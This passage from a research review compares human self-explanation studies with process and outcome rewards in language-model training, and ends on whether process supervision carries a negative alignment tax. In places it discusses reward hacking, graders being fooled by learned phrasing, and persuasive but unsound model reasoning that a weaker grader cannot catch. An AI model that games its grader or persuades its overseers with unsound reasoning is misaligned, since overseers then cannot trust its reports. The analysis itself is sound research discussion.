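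Help with explaining made a clear difference only to learners' understanding of concepts. In about half of the mathematics experiments, learners either practised explaining beforehand or gave their explanations in a structured form, such as by filling in blanks. The effect on understanding concepts was 0.67 larger in those experiments. Controlling for study time made no significant difference, but the estimates were imprecise. For procedures, the effect was 0.34 smaller in experiments with equal study time, a difference larger than the average effect of 0.28.

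### Explaining compared with more practice

Researchers can better judge whether explaining is worth the time if the comparison group spends the same amount of time on something else useful. Several experiments have done this with young children and the equals sign, which many children read as an instruction to add. Given 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8, they may write 15 (the sum of the numbers before the sign) or 23 (the sum of all the numbers) instead of 7.

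Prompts to explain had looked promising on these problems. Rittle-Johnson (2006) had children solve six of them and asked some to explain how and why answers were right or wrong. The children who explained were better at solving the problems and at adapting their methods to new ones, immediately and two weeks later. This was true whether the experimenter had taught them a method or asked them to invent one. They showed no extra gain in understanding the concept, and their explanations seldom mentioned it. They also spent more time on the problems, because both groups solved the same number.

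Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009), in *In pursuit of knowledge*, compared children who explained with children who didn't but were given twice as many problems, so that both groups would spend a similar amount of time. The children who explained did no better on any measure. However, all the children had first had a lesson on what the equals sign means, which may have supplied the connections they would otherwise have made by explaining. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012) also found no benefit from prompts to explain over extra practice, whether children worked on the problems before or after a lesson on the concept.

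In *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) taught 69 children, aged about seven to ten, to solve the problems by adding the three numbers on one side and subtracting the number on the other. They left out the lesson on the concept and didn't tell the children why the method works. They then randomly assigned the children to three groups.

| Group | Children | Problems solved | Average minutes |
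|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 17 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Double practice | 31 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Practice and explaining | 21 | 6 | 14.3 |

After each problem, children in the explaining group saw a right answer and a common wrong answer from two imaginary pupils. They explained how each pupil might have got the answer and why it was right or wrong. They ended with better knowledge of both concepts and procedures than children who solved the same six problems, but had no reliable advantage in either over children who did double practice. They did somewhat better than the double-practice group at recognising valid forms of equation, such as 8 = 3 + 5, and at adapting the method to new problems, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.061 and p = 0.065). The double-practice group scored highest on problems like the ones they had practised, though not reliably so.

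These results don't show that the advantage of explaining disappears at equal time, because the groups were so small that the study had less than an even chance of detecting differences of the size it found. The explaining group also took over two minutes longer, which should have favoured it. In addition, the researchers tightened their rule for including children after finding that some already did well on the problems. Most plausibly, explaining retains a small advantage in transfer, and much of its apparent benefit in earlier experiments came from the extra time.

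The children's explanations were also less conceptual than the prompts invited. When asked why an answer was right, they described a procedure 57% of the time and mentioned that the two sides must be equal only 6% of the time. Still, children who described a correct procedure more often did better on the tests of concepts. Describing procedures may have helped them understand the concepts, or children who understood more may have found procedures easier to describe.

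The null results after a concept lesson suggest that knowledge can make explaining redundant. In a 2006 experiment by Gerjets, Scheiter and Catrambone, the worked examples already contained full explanations, and students who also had to explain them did worse on new problems than students who only read them. Several studies have found that learners with little background gain most from prompts, but two found that learners needed a certain amount of knowledge to benefit from explaining wrong examples alongside right ones. Learners probably benefit most when they don't already have the explanation but can work it out.

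### What learners miss while they explain

Explaining also changes what learners pay attention to, so it can improve one kind of knowledge while impairing another. In a 2011 experiment by Berthold and colleagues, college students worked through a computer-based lesson on tax law. Some answered prompts to connect the material to its underlying principles, while others took notes. The prompted students wrote more about the principles and understood them better, but they did fewer calculations as they studied and were worse at solving problems afterwards. Berthold and Renkl had found the same trade-off in 2009 among high-school students learning probability, with prompts to explain, for example, why they should multiply to find the number of possible outcomes.

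In a 2006 study by Große and Renkl, however, students prompted to compare two methods for solving the same problem understood the concepts less well than those who only studied the examples, and were no better at the procedures. The content of the prompt matters. In a 2011 physics experiment, students transferred what they learned better when prompted to fill in the reasoning missing from each step than when asked what new information the step gave them. The researchers thought the first kind of prompt suited the material better because the reasons for the steps were hard to see and the students had few misconceptions to correct.

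Even young children show a version of this effect. In 2014, Legare and Lombrozo gave preschoolers a task about cause and effect and asked some to explain what they saw. Those children were better at applying the causal mechanism to a new task, but worse at remembering details such as the colours of the objects. Explaining seems to make learners look for a general pattern and pay less attention to features that don't belong to it.

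Looking for a pattern hurts learning when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in 2013 with categories whose rule held for most examples. One experiment used man-made objects, and another used descriptions of people. College students who explained why each example belonged to its category had more trouble learning the exceptions than students who thought aloud or prepared to explain later. They were also more likely to leave out exceptions when describing the categories, and to apply the rule to new cases whose features contradicted it.

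This can lower accuracy. Suppose a rule classifies eight of ten examples correctly. A learner who always follows the rule gets 80%, while one who memorises all ten examples gets 100%. On new examples, the rule still gives about 80%, but memorising the old ones doesn't help. Whether explaining raises or lowers a score therefore depends on whether the test uses old or new examples and on how many exceptions the rule has.

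Self-explanation may help less in subjects with many exceptions, such as English grammar, where no simple rule covers every case of why speakers go to "the cinema" but to "bed". In experiments published from 2009 onwards, Wylie, Koedinger and Mitamura had adults learning English as a second language explain correct examples of grammar rules. These learners became better at stating the rule than learners who only studied or practised, but no better at using it. Explaining also took substantially longer, so they learned less per hour. Most of the evidence for self-explanation comes from mathematics and science, where a few principles cover nearly every case, so the pooled averages may overstate its value elsewhere.

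### Explaining a wrong answer

In most of the successful experiments, learners explained material they knew to be correct. The results are worse when they explain their own ideas. In 1995, Siegler gave five-year-olds problems about whether rearranging a row of objects changes how many there are. One group explained their own answers before learning whether they were right. Another group explained the correct answer after trying each problem, and a third heard whether they were right but explained nothing. The children who explained correct answers solved substantially more new problems than those who explained their own, who did no better than those who explained nothing.

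Explaining a mistaken belief can even do harm. In 2009, Kuhn and Katz had middle-school students predict the results of experiments in which several factors might affect the outcome. Some had to explain why they thought each factor would or wouldn't matter. Their theories were often wrong, and they later did worse than the other students at drawing conclusions from evidence. Putting their theories into words may have made them pay less attention to contradictory results.

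Whether explaining helps seems to depend on whether learners know if what they are explaining is true, rather than on whether they came up with it themselves. In 1962, Gagné and Smith asked some high-school boys to give a reason for each move they made in a series of fairly easy puzzles. The boys usually made the right moves, and those who had given reasons did better on harder puzzles later. Learners can also gain from explaining an answer that someone has told them is wrong. In a 2008 experiment on water displacement by Siegler and Chen, children who explained both the right outcome and why a common prediction was wrong transferred their knowledge better than those who explained only the right outcome.

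### Tutors that grade explanations

A tutor that checks explanations can tell learners when their reasoning is wrong before they build on it. In most research on self-explanation, learners get no feedback on the quality of their explanations. Bisra's pooled average excludes treatments that combined explaining with feedback, as well as those in which learners only picked a rule. We can therefore learn little from it about graded explanations, which are the closest thing in this literature to a reward for good reasoning.

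The best-known classroom test is by Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*. They used a Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides students through problems and responds to each step. Koedinger and Aleven (2026), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, consider such programs especially suitable for testing theories of learning by doing. In the 2002 experiments, high-school students solved geometry problems, and some also had to justify each step by choosing a principle from a glossary. For example, if two angles of a triangle were 50° and 60°, a student who entered 70° for the third would also have to pick the principle that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. The program checked both the number and the reason.

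In both experiments, the students who gave reasons were better at explaining their solutions and more successful on transfer problems. Aleven and Koedinger think that these students ended with less shallow knowledge of procedures, and with verbal knowledge that was better connected to what they saw in the diagrams. One shallow rule would be that angles are equal if they look equal. This rule often gives the right answer on textbook diagrams, and a program that checked only numbers would accept those answers, much as an outcome reward accepts a lucky guess. A student who must also name a principle has a reason to look for a better rule.

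This result is stronger than most because the other students were given more problems to make study time comparable. McEldoon and colleagues found only one other published study that had done this, by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson, and it showed no benefit. But besides explaining, the geometry students got conceptual information from the glossary and feedback from the program when a reason was wrong. The experiments are good evidence for this combination, but they can't show which part of it helped.

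Students can guess when they choose explanations from a list. Aleven, Koedinger and Popescu later built a tutor that let students type explanations in their own words and replied with corrections. Students who typed their explanations learned about as much as those who chose from a list, while solving fewer problems. But the tutor needed hundreds of handwritten rules to interpret what students typed, which made it hard to extend to new subjects.

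Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, used a language model, GPT-5.1, for the grading instead. They recruited American adults online for a calculus lesson on limits and derivatives, and 92 finished. Everyone practised for 60 minutes, learned at once whether each answer was right, and had to keep trying until it was. One group did nothing else. A second group then chose an explanation from a menu of one correct principle and two misconceptions, and couldn't continue until they chose correctly. A third group wrote an explanation, and the model scored it 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 and commented on it. The program showed a reference explanation after two unsuccessful attempts.

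The researchers compared the model's scores with two people's scores on 160 explanations from an earlier trial. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two people agreed with each other at 0.70. The model's scores agreed with each person's at 0.66 to 0.68, and with their joint scores at 0.78. The model was therefore about as reliable as a single human grader.

| Group | People | Problems completed | Score before | Score after |
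|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 29 | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Explanation from a menu | 35 | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Written explanation with feedback | 28 | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

People who wrote explanations spent about three and a half minutes on each problem, compared with one minute for those who only practised. They completed less than a third as many problems but improved by about the same amount, and neither explaining group differed significantly from the practice group on the final test. Explaining therefore raised scores about as much per hour as practice did.

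The researchers were mainly interested in transfer questions that didn't give enough information for an answer. Suppose that a function equals x² up to x = 1 and that its graph continues without a break after that, but its slope beyond that point isn't given. Is the function differentiable at x = 1, meaning that it has a single well-defined slope there? The slope just before that point is 2, so the function is differentiable only if the slope just after it is also 2, and the right response is that there isn't enough information to tell.

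On these questions, people who had written explanations during practice scored 11.9 percentage points higher on their test explanations. They also chose the right answer more often, by 9.3 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.183). The menu group had no significant advantage on either measure. Across all the written explanations on the test, the writing group's advantage was 7.3 points, just short of significance.

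Even the main result is fragile. Its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 22.6 points, and the test contained only two questions of this kind. The paper gives a p-value of 0.030, but its reported t-value of 2.06 corresponds to about 0.04. Another 104 people passed the screening but dropped out, though at similar rates in each group. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a real gain in right answers.

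Another problem is that the same model, with the same instructions, graded explanations during practice and on the test. The writing group had spent an hour learning which explanations this grader scored highly, while the others had written explanations only on the first test, which gave no feedback. The writing group may have understood the mathematics better, or they may have learned to include phrases that earn a high score. The weaker result on right answers fits the second possibility but doesn't rule out the first.

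An example in the paper shows how a learner might satisfy the grader without understanding. Asked why a function can be continuous at a point but not differentiable there, a learner first wrote "Because it is what it is" and got no credit. The second attempt mentioned a sharp corner and got partial credit. The program then displayed the reference explanation, and the learner's third attempt repeated its opening almost word for word. A high score for that attempt would show that the learner had read the explanation, but not that they could write one for a different function.

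The menu was easier to guess from than the geometry students' glossary of principles, because anyone could get past three options in at most three clicks. This may help explain why the menu group gained nothing while the geometry students benefited from choosing reasons. But the subjects, the learners and the length of the lessons also differed, and Chen and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

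Chen and colleagues also note that the writing group received much more feedback than the practice group, so their results don't isolate the effect of explaining. They recommend adding a group that gets the feedback without having to explain. Having people or a different model grade the final explanations, without knowing which group wrote them, would also help. If the writing group kept its advantage under a grader it had never practised with, that would be much better evidence that grading explanations improves understanding.

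## Which limits are shared by people and models

Most of the psychologists in the last section asked learners to explain but didn't grade the explanations. The nearest machine equivalent is telling a model to reason in writing before it answers, but a learner may remember what they worked out, whereas the instruction doesn't change the model. Process-reward training grades the model's reasoning and uses the grades to change the model. In comparisons of process and outcome rewards, both models usually write out their reasoning, so both get any benefit that comes from explaining alone. Better human evidence about rewards comes from people who know that someone will judge how they reach their decisions.

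The table pairs four limits on self-explanation with the closest machine results. A pair is supported by experiment if researchers gave people and models versions of the same task and both did worse. It is suggestive if separate experiments show similar patterns, and merely verbal if the two results can be described the same way but probably have different causes.

| Limit in people | Nearest machine result | Strength of the parallel |
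|---|---|---|
| Explaining leads learners to over-general rules | Written reasoning leads models to follow a shortcut and miss its exceptions | Supported by experiment |
| Much of the benefit disappears when others practise for the same time | Grading uses computing that could pay for more training, and longer reasoning can lower accuracy | Suggestive |
| Learners who already have the explanation gain little | More capable models do best with shorter reasoning | Suggestive |
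| Explaining one's own unchecked ideas can reinforce mistakes | Training against a weak grader rewards bad reasoning | Merely verbal |

Unchecked explanations are only partly comparable to weak graders. Nobody told the students whether their mistaken theories were right, so their mistakes went unrewarded, whereas a weak grader rewards mistakes repeatedly, like a teacher who regularly praises wrong explanations.

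### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best direct test. It adapted six tasks on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking or deliberation makes people do worse, and tested models on them with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Effect of written reasoning on the models |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits the hidden pattern behind 15 examples | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
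| Pick out a face just seen from five similar ones | All six models fell, by 2.0 to 14.4 points |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles, where a simple rule has exceptions | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
| Say whether two statements contradict each other | GPT-4o gained over 40 points on two of three sets, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 on the same two |
| Judge how much water makes two glasses spill at the same angle | No significant change |
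| Choose the best of four flats from a long list of features | Mostly gains, of 10 to 14 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

On the letter strings, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0% on the same 440 problems. This 36.3-point gap is the largest loss in the paper, but reasoning may not account for all of it because the models are different. GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points when it reasoned before answering is clearer evidence of the effect of reasoning. Six other models lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no reliable change.

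The vehicle task gives the closest match to human behaviour. Liu and colleagues adapted it from the 2013 experiments in which explaining made exceptions harder to learn. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o labelled all ten correctly by the second or third pass. With written reasoning, it still got only about eight right after 15 passes, which is the score for following the rule and ignoring its exceptions. When the researchers firmly told the model to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as without, so reasoning had led it to the wrong method but hadn't made the task impossible.

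For the three tasks without a consistent loss, Liu and colleagues point to differences between people and models. Models' training text contains a lot of formal logic, while the people in the original logic experiment had no training in it. Models have no bodily experience of tilting a glass, so reasoning in words doesn't displace a better method. They can also reread every fact about the flats, whereas people saw each fact for four seconds. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might be responsible instead.

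They also checked whether the human research had helped them find failures. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of reasoning with direct answering, and no sample had an average loss as large as that of their own 50 comparisons. But those 50 came from only six tasks, so they are far from independent, and three of the tasks showed no consistent loss.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, later tested models trained to reason, including OpenAI's o3, alongside non-reasoning models. The models had to work out the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from short records of play. Some rules were ordinary and others were unusual, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of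 the unusual chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts got less than 25%.

The models in this comparison differed in more than reasoning. For example, the DeepSeek reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, and it also judged whether each answer matched the true rule. The study extends the pattern to newer models, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from reasoning.

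People and models may also fail on the same task for different reasons. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that written reasoning lowers performance when a model must learn a pattern from examples in its prompt. One cause it identifies is that the reasoning adds text between the examples and the answer, which disrupts the model's use of the examples. This could contribute to the losses on the letter strings and the vehicles, and it has no obvious human counterpart. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models the same new word-analogy task and found that interference from words with similar meanings hurt both. The interference also led people to reason step by step, but it is not yet known whether such reasoning helps people and models for the same reason.

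### When more reasoning stops helping

The effort of explaining or grading is only a reason to compare methods on equal budgets. A closer parallel between people and models would be evidence that more reasoning stops being worthwhile. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for little gain.

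Jin and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Let e be the difference between the model's current belief and the right answer. After step k,

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ,

where γ is how far the model shifts its belief, ε is random error, and α measures how well the question it has set itself bears on what it still has wrong. A perfectly chosen question has an α of 1, and a misleading one has a negative α. With γ = 0.5, an α of 1 halves the error at each step, while an α of −0.4 increases it by 20%.

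Suppose that 90% of chains stay on the good track and 10% stay on the misleading one. If the squared error starts at 1 and there is no random error, its average is 0.37 after one step, 0.26 after two, 0.31 after three and 0.43 after four. Two steps are best because after that the growing errors in a few chains outweigh the small improvements in the rest. The average falls and then rises only because the misleading chains stay misleading. If each step had the same independent chance of being misleading, the average would only fall or only rise. The damage comes from building on a wrong idea, much as the students with mistaken theories did.

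A model that tends to be right at once has less to gain from further reasoning. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), earlier work found that the best length of reasoning shrinks as models become more capable. This resembles the finding that explaining doesn't help people, and can even harm them, when worked examples already contain the explanation. The causes may differ, however. The earlier work attributes the decline to errors that accumulate with each step, while *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes it to limits on the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. For people, redundant explaining probably takes time and attention away from other things.

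Newer tests also show that the effect depends on the task. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer on questions about what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so length was probably part of the cause. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification, like students guessing at an explanation from a list of choices. They were less likely to pick wrong options when made to reason first and then match the result to the options.

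### Training a model to predict explanations

A model can also learn by reproducing correct explanations, a method distinct from prompting and grading. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, using agents that moved around simulated rooms. Each room contained four objects, and an agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. During training, the agent had a side task of predicting short, program-generated explanations of what it was looking at and why its choice was right or wrong. It received no explanations during testing.

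Agents trained this way solved over 90% of the problems in both two- and three-dimensional rooms. Agents trained on the reward alone did little better than chance in the three-dimensional rooms. In the two-dimensional rooms, they learned to use colour and position but generally ignored shape and texture, so they succeeded only when colour or position mattered.

Another experiment made the reward deliberately ambiguous. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so following any one of these features earned full reward. The explanations mentioned only one of them. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained with explanations chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, while agents trained without them favoured colour. The two circle formulas that agree at radius 2 pose the same problem.

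Only agents trained with explanations learned to run experiments. Each agent had three trials in which to change an object's colour, shape or texture and see which feature earned a reward, followed by a fourth trial worth ten times as much. But the explanations in this task named the feature that mattered, so agents trained with them had much more information to learn from than those trained on reward alone.

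Lampinen and colleagues checked whether any extra information would have worked as well. Training agents to reconstruct what they saw, which supplies far more detail, didn't produce the same benefit. Neither did irrelevant explanations, although irrelevant search records had worked well for the small maze models. Giving agents the explanations to read, instead of having them predict the text, didn't help either. This resembles the advantage of producing an explanation over being given one, but the researchers suspect a simpler reason, that an agent can easily ignore something it only reads.

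These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, because explanations led the agents away from shortcuts, while reasoning led GPT-4o into one. This may be because the agents' explanations came from a program with the correct rule built in, whereas GPT-4o had to find the rule itself. The agents also started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions, while a person can learn from a single explanation. Lampinen and colleagues warn that forcing a system to follow simple explanations could do harm in subjects too complex to explain simply.

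### Judging people by their process or their results

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people expect to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which only the result counts. These correspond roughly to process and outcome rewards. Most real systems mix the two, according to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

Early research mostly favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates studied people judging the attitudes of others. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but gives no advice. People who had to justify their judgements had a better sense of how reliable those judgements were, but they also used irrelevant information more often.

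The advantage of process accountability depended on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people estimate a quantity from several clues. People held accountable for their process judged better than those held accountable for outcomes when each clue added a fixed amount, as if every extra bedroom raised a house's price by the same sum. They did no better when the effect of one clue depended on another. The researchers think process accountability makes people work harder at weighing each clue separately, which suits only the simpler tasks. For the complex ones, people do better by comparing a new case with cases they remember, and process accountability didn't improve that.

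*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) came closer to testing the effect of adding a process reward to an outcome reward. In its first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length and spots. Everyone saw the right value after each of 250 practice estimates and earned money for accuracy. One group also had to explain 20 randomly chosen estimates, and had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if another person could reproduce their estimates from the explanations.

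On new bugs, the explaining group's typical error was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50, compared with 5.5 for people who only made estimates. The difference wasn't reliable, and the results were more than five times as likely if the groups were equal than if they differed. Explaining also didn't help in a second experiment, which used a task where clues simply added up. De Langhe and colleagues had found a benefit on that kind of task, and the different comparison groups may explain why. They compared people accountable for process with people accountable for results, while Hoffmann and colleagues' control group wasn't accountable to anyone. The voucher also rewarded explanations that someone else could use, which is closer to rewarding legibility than soundness.

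Outcome accountability did better in the longest and largest of these studies. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes 1,850 people who spent ten months forecasting political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All had the same training in good forecasting habits. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy (outcome accountability), on process, or equally on both.

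Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources. The other half came from how other trained forecasters rated the forecasters' written reasons. The Brier score measured accuracy by summing the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Giving 75% to an event that occurs, and 25% to the alternative, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

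| Forecasters judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 |
| Results and process equally | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

Individual forecasters differed less. Those judged on process were slightly less accurate than those judged on results, and those judged on both were about as accurate as the results group. The process group kept pace on questions that opened early in the tournament but fell behind on later ones. Chang and colleagues think that people judged on results were freer to drop standard practices that weren't working.

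Forecasters who reported using the recommended habits more often were more accurate in every group. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. A habit that goes with good judgement when people choose it freely may be less useful when they adopt it for a score. The same risk arises when a grader learns which steps usually precede right answers. But the results group received accuracy scores throughout, while the process group received them only at the end, so better feedback could explain some of the difference. The researchers also tested only one version of process accountability.

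Process accountability has worked best where people could succeed by weighing each piece of information carefully. Outcome accountability has worked better where conditions kept changing and nobody could specify the best method in advance, as long as people got frequent, clear results to learn from.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the forecasting study, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to a respected audience whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Otherwise, people may adopt the audience's opinions.

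Training soon fits a model to whatever its grader rewards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from millions of attempts, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' participants justified 20 estimates, and the forecasters got one process score a month without knowing exactly which habits counted. With so little practice, people have few chances to discover what a grader misses, so human studies probably understate the risk of reward hacking.

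Teachers also usually know more than their students. Many experiments on process rewards have the same advantage because a large model grades a smaller one, but a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger model to grade it. The forecasting study is a closer human parallel to that case because the people who rated the written reasons were also forecasters. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time in response to reasons from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the results group. The average change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons, so being judged on process had made people more persuasive without making their individual arguments more informative. Readers still benefited, because 85% of all changes were improvements. Persuasiveness would be more dangerous in a model whose grader couldn't reliably tell good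 reasons from bad ones.

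## Whether better performance amounts to a negative alignment tax

Several of the process rewards described so far raised final accuracy, so their tax was negative if measured by accuracy alone. A negative alignment tax in the full sense also requires better behaviour. A reward that adds four points of accuracy and changes nothing else is a better training method, but it hasn't helped with alignment.

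### How the term came to cover gains

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry cites a 2017 article by Yudkowsky on how much development time alignment would add. Christiano was more concerned that someone might have to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what they want and one that is more competent.

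Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the tax in language models and found that it could be positive or negative. Before each test question, they showed the model fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, this made small models worse but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, scores fell slightly at every model size, although changing the format of the questions affected them far more. The researchers headed these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

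In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, described three burdens that alignment can place on a developer. A performance tax is a loss of ability. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time and payments to human graders. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay in releasing a model. (AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date.) InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback, had all three. It did worse than its starting model, GPT-3, on some translation and question-answering tests. By Leike's rough guess, its development cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3's, and the work took about nine months.

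Leike also suggested measuring the performance tax in extra compute. If an aligned model has to write two solutions and keep the better one to match an unaligned model's single solution, its tax is 100%. By the same measure, if a model trained with process rewards does as well with one solution as an outcome-trained model does with two, its tax is −50%. The process-trained model could still have a large development tax if people had to label the solution steps used to train its grader.

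### OpenAI's claim

On 31 May 2023, OpenAI said that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". Its evidence was an experiment by Lightman and colleagues, who used their step grader only to choose among finished solutions.

The announcement also said that process supervision benefits alignment because it directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse and should make that reasoning easier to interpret. OpenAI expected these benefits from training a model on the grades. The experiment didn't do this, and its performance gain came from a different use of the grader.

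A user who sees only the chosen solutions may still be better off, because a grader that avoids doubtful steps probably picks sounder solutions as well as more accurate ones. But OpenAI supported its claim with the share of chosen solutions that had the right final answer, which includes lucky guesses. Step graders also lost their lead when Lee and colleagues compared graders across fourteen subjects, so the restriction to mathematics matters.

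### What a negative tax requires

To show that a method has a negative alignment tax, researchers would need evidence for four things:

- **Performance:** the model does better for the same total cost, including the cost of labels and grading.
- **Alignment:** a property that matters for alignment also improves, and someone has measured it.
- **Common cause:** the same change to the same model produces both gains.
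- **Persistence:** the gains continue when the model becomes more capable than its grader.

A study can easily report better performance and better alignment without showing that they have a common cause. The conversations that Askell and colleagues used also made models' writing less toxic, but that result came from the general versions of the models, while the programming scores came from versions with extra training on code.

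The table shows how far some of the studies described earlier meet the conditions on performance and alignment.

| Study | Final accuracy | Quality of the reasoning | Cost of grading included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Higher, in selection only | Not measured | No |
| Wang and colleagues (*PRIME*) | About 4 points higher | Not measured | No, only equal training steps |
| Setlur and colleagues | More than 7% higher | Not measured | No |
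| Ding and colleagues | 3.8 points higher | Fewer flawed solutions in small samples | Partly, at under 20% extra time |
| Jia, Zhang and Jiang | 2.3 points higher | 7.3 points more right answers with support | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Almost 2 points higher | 6% of right answers flawed instead of 8% | Yes, by estimate |
| Yu and colleagues | About the same | Clearer and more closely tied to the answer | No |

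Ye and colleagues come closest to showing a negative alignment tax, because they compared accuracy at equal estimated computing. However, the improvement in reasoning was small, and only one model judged it. Jia, Zhang and Jiang found a much larger improvement but did not count the computing their judge used. Together, these results make it fairly likely that a well-designed reward can modestly improve both accuracy and reasoning in small models.

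It is less clear that the improved property is the one that matters. Sound steps in a mathematical solution help anyone who has to check it. Safety researchers also hope that a model with good reasoning habits will be more honest about its work or less inclined to cheat on a task, but none of these studies tested this.

There is even less evidence on whether the performance gains persist. The models that Setlur and colleagues trained overtook the small model used to measure their progress and kept improving. But in every training study in the table, the reward still depended partly on an answer key. Developers most need a grader of reasoning when they have no answer key to make up for the grader's mistakes.

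### Which version competition would favour

The sign of the tax matters mainly because it affects whether developers adopt safer methods. OpenAI argued in its announcement that pressure to deploy the most capable model can keep developers from using a safer method, and that a negative tax could encourage them to use it. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between companies' models. Even a company without rivals has reasons to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers. If the safer method also performs better, nobody has to persuade companies to use it or get them to agree on a common standard.

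But a company that adopts a method for its performance will also adjust it for performance. "Process reward" covers many designs, and the one that gives the most right answers may not give the best reasoning. In the experiment by Palandye, Glick and Kaul, rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. A company choosing by accuracy would take that design over one that based a tenth of the reward on the answer. It would gain under three points of accuracy and lose most of the valid reasoning, and it could still truthfully advertise that it rewards its model's reasoning.

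Rewarding progress can also improve accuracy without making the reasoning sounder. If it improves performance more than rewarding soundness does, competition will favour it, and the safety argument for process supervision won't apply to the methods companies use.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Of the rewards that Jia, Zhang and Jiang compared, the most accurate also led to the best-supported answers. Developers will sometimes accept slightly worse performance, as DeepSeek did to keep its model's reasoning in one language. Companies have a commercial reason to provide reasoning that customers want to read, but much less reason to remove flaws that customers never notice.

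Leike also described a case where even a large tax would be affordable. Suppose a company uses AI to do the alignment research for its next model, and this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the model. If a safer AI needs extra computing equal to ten times the original amount, a tax of 1,000%, the research still costs only 11% as much as the model. The AI doing the research doesn't have to compete for customers, so its developer can choose the reward that gives the soundest reasoning.

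### The price of solutions that a weaker checker can follow

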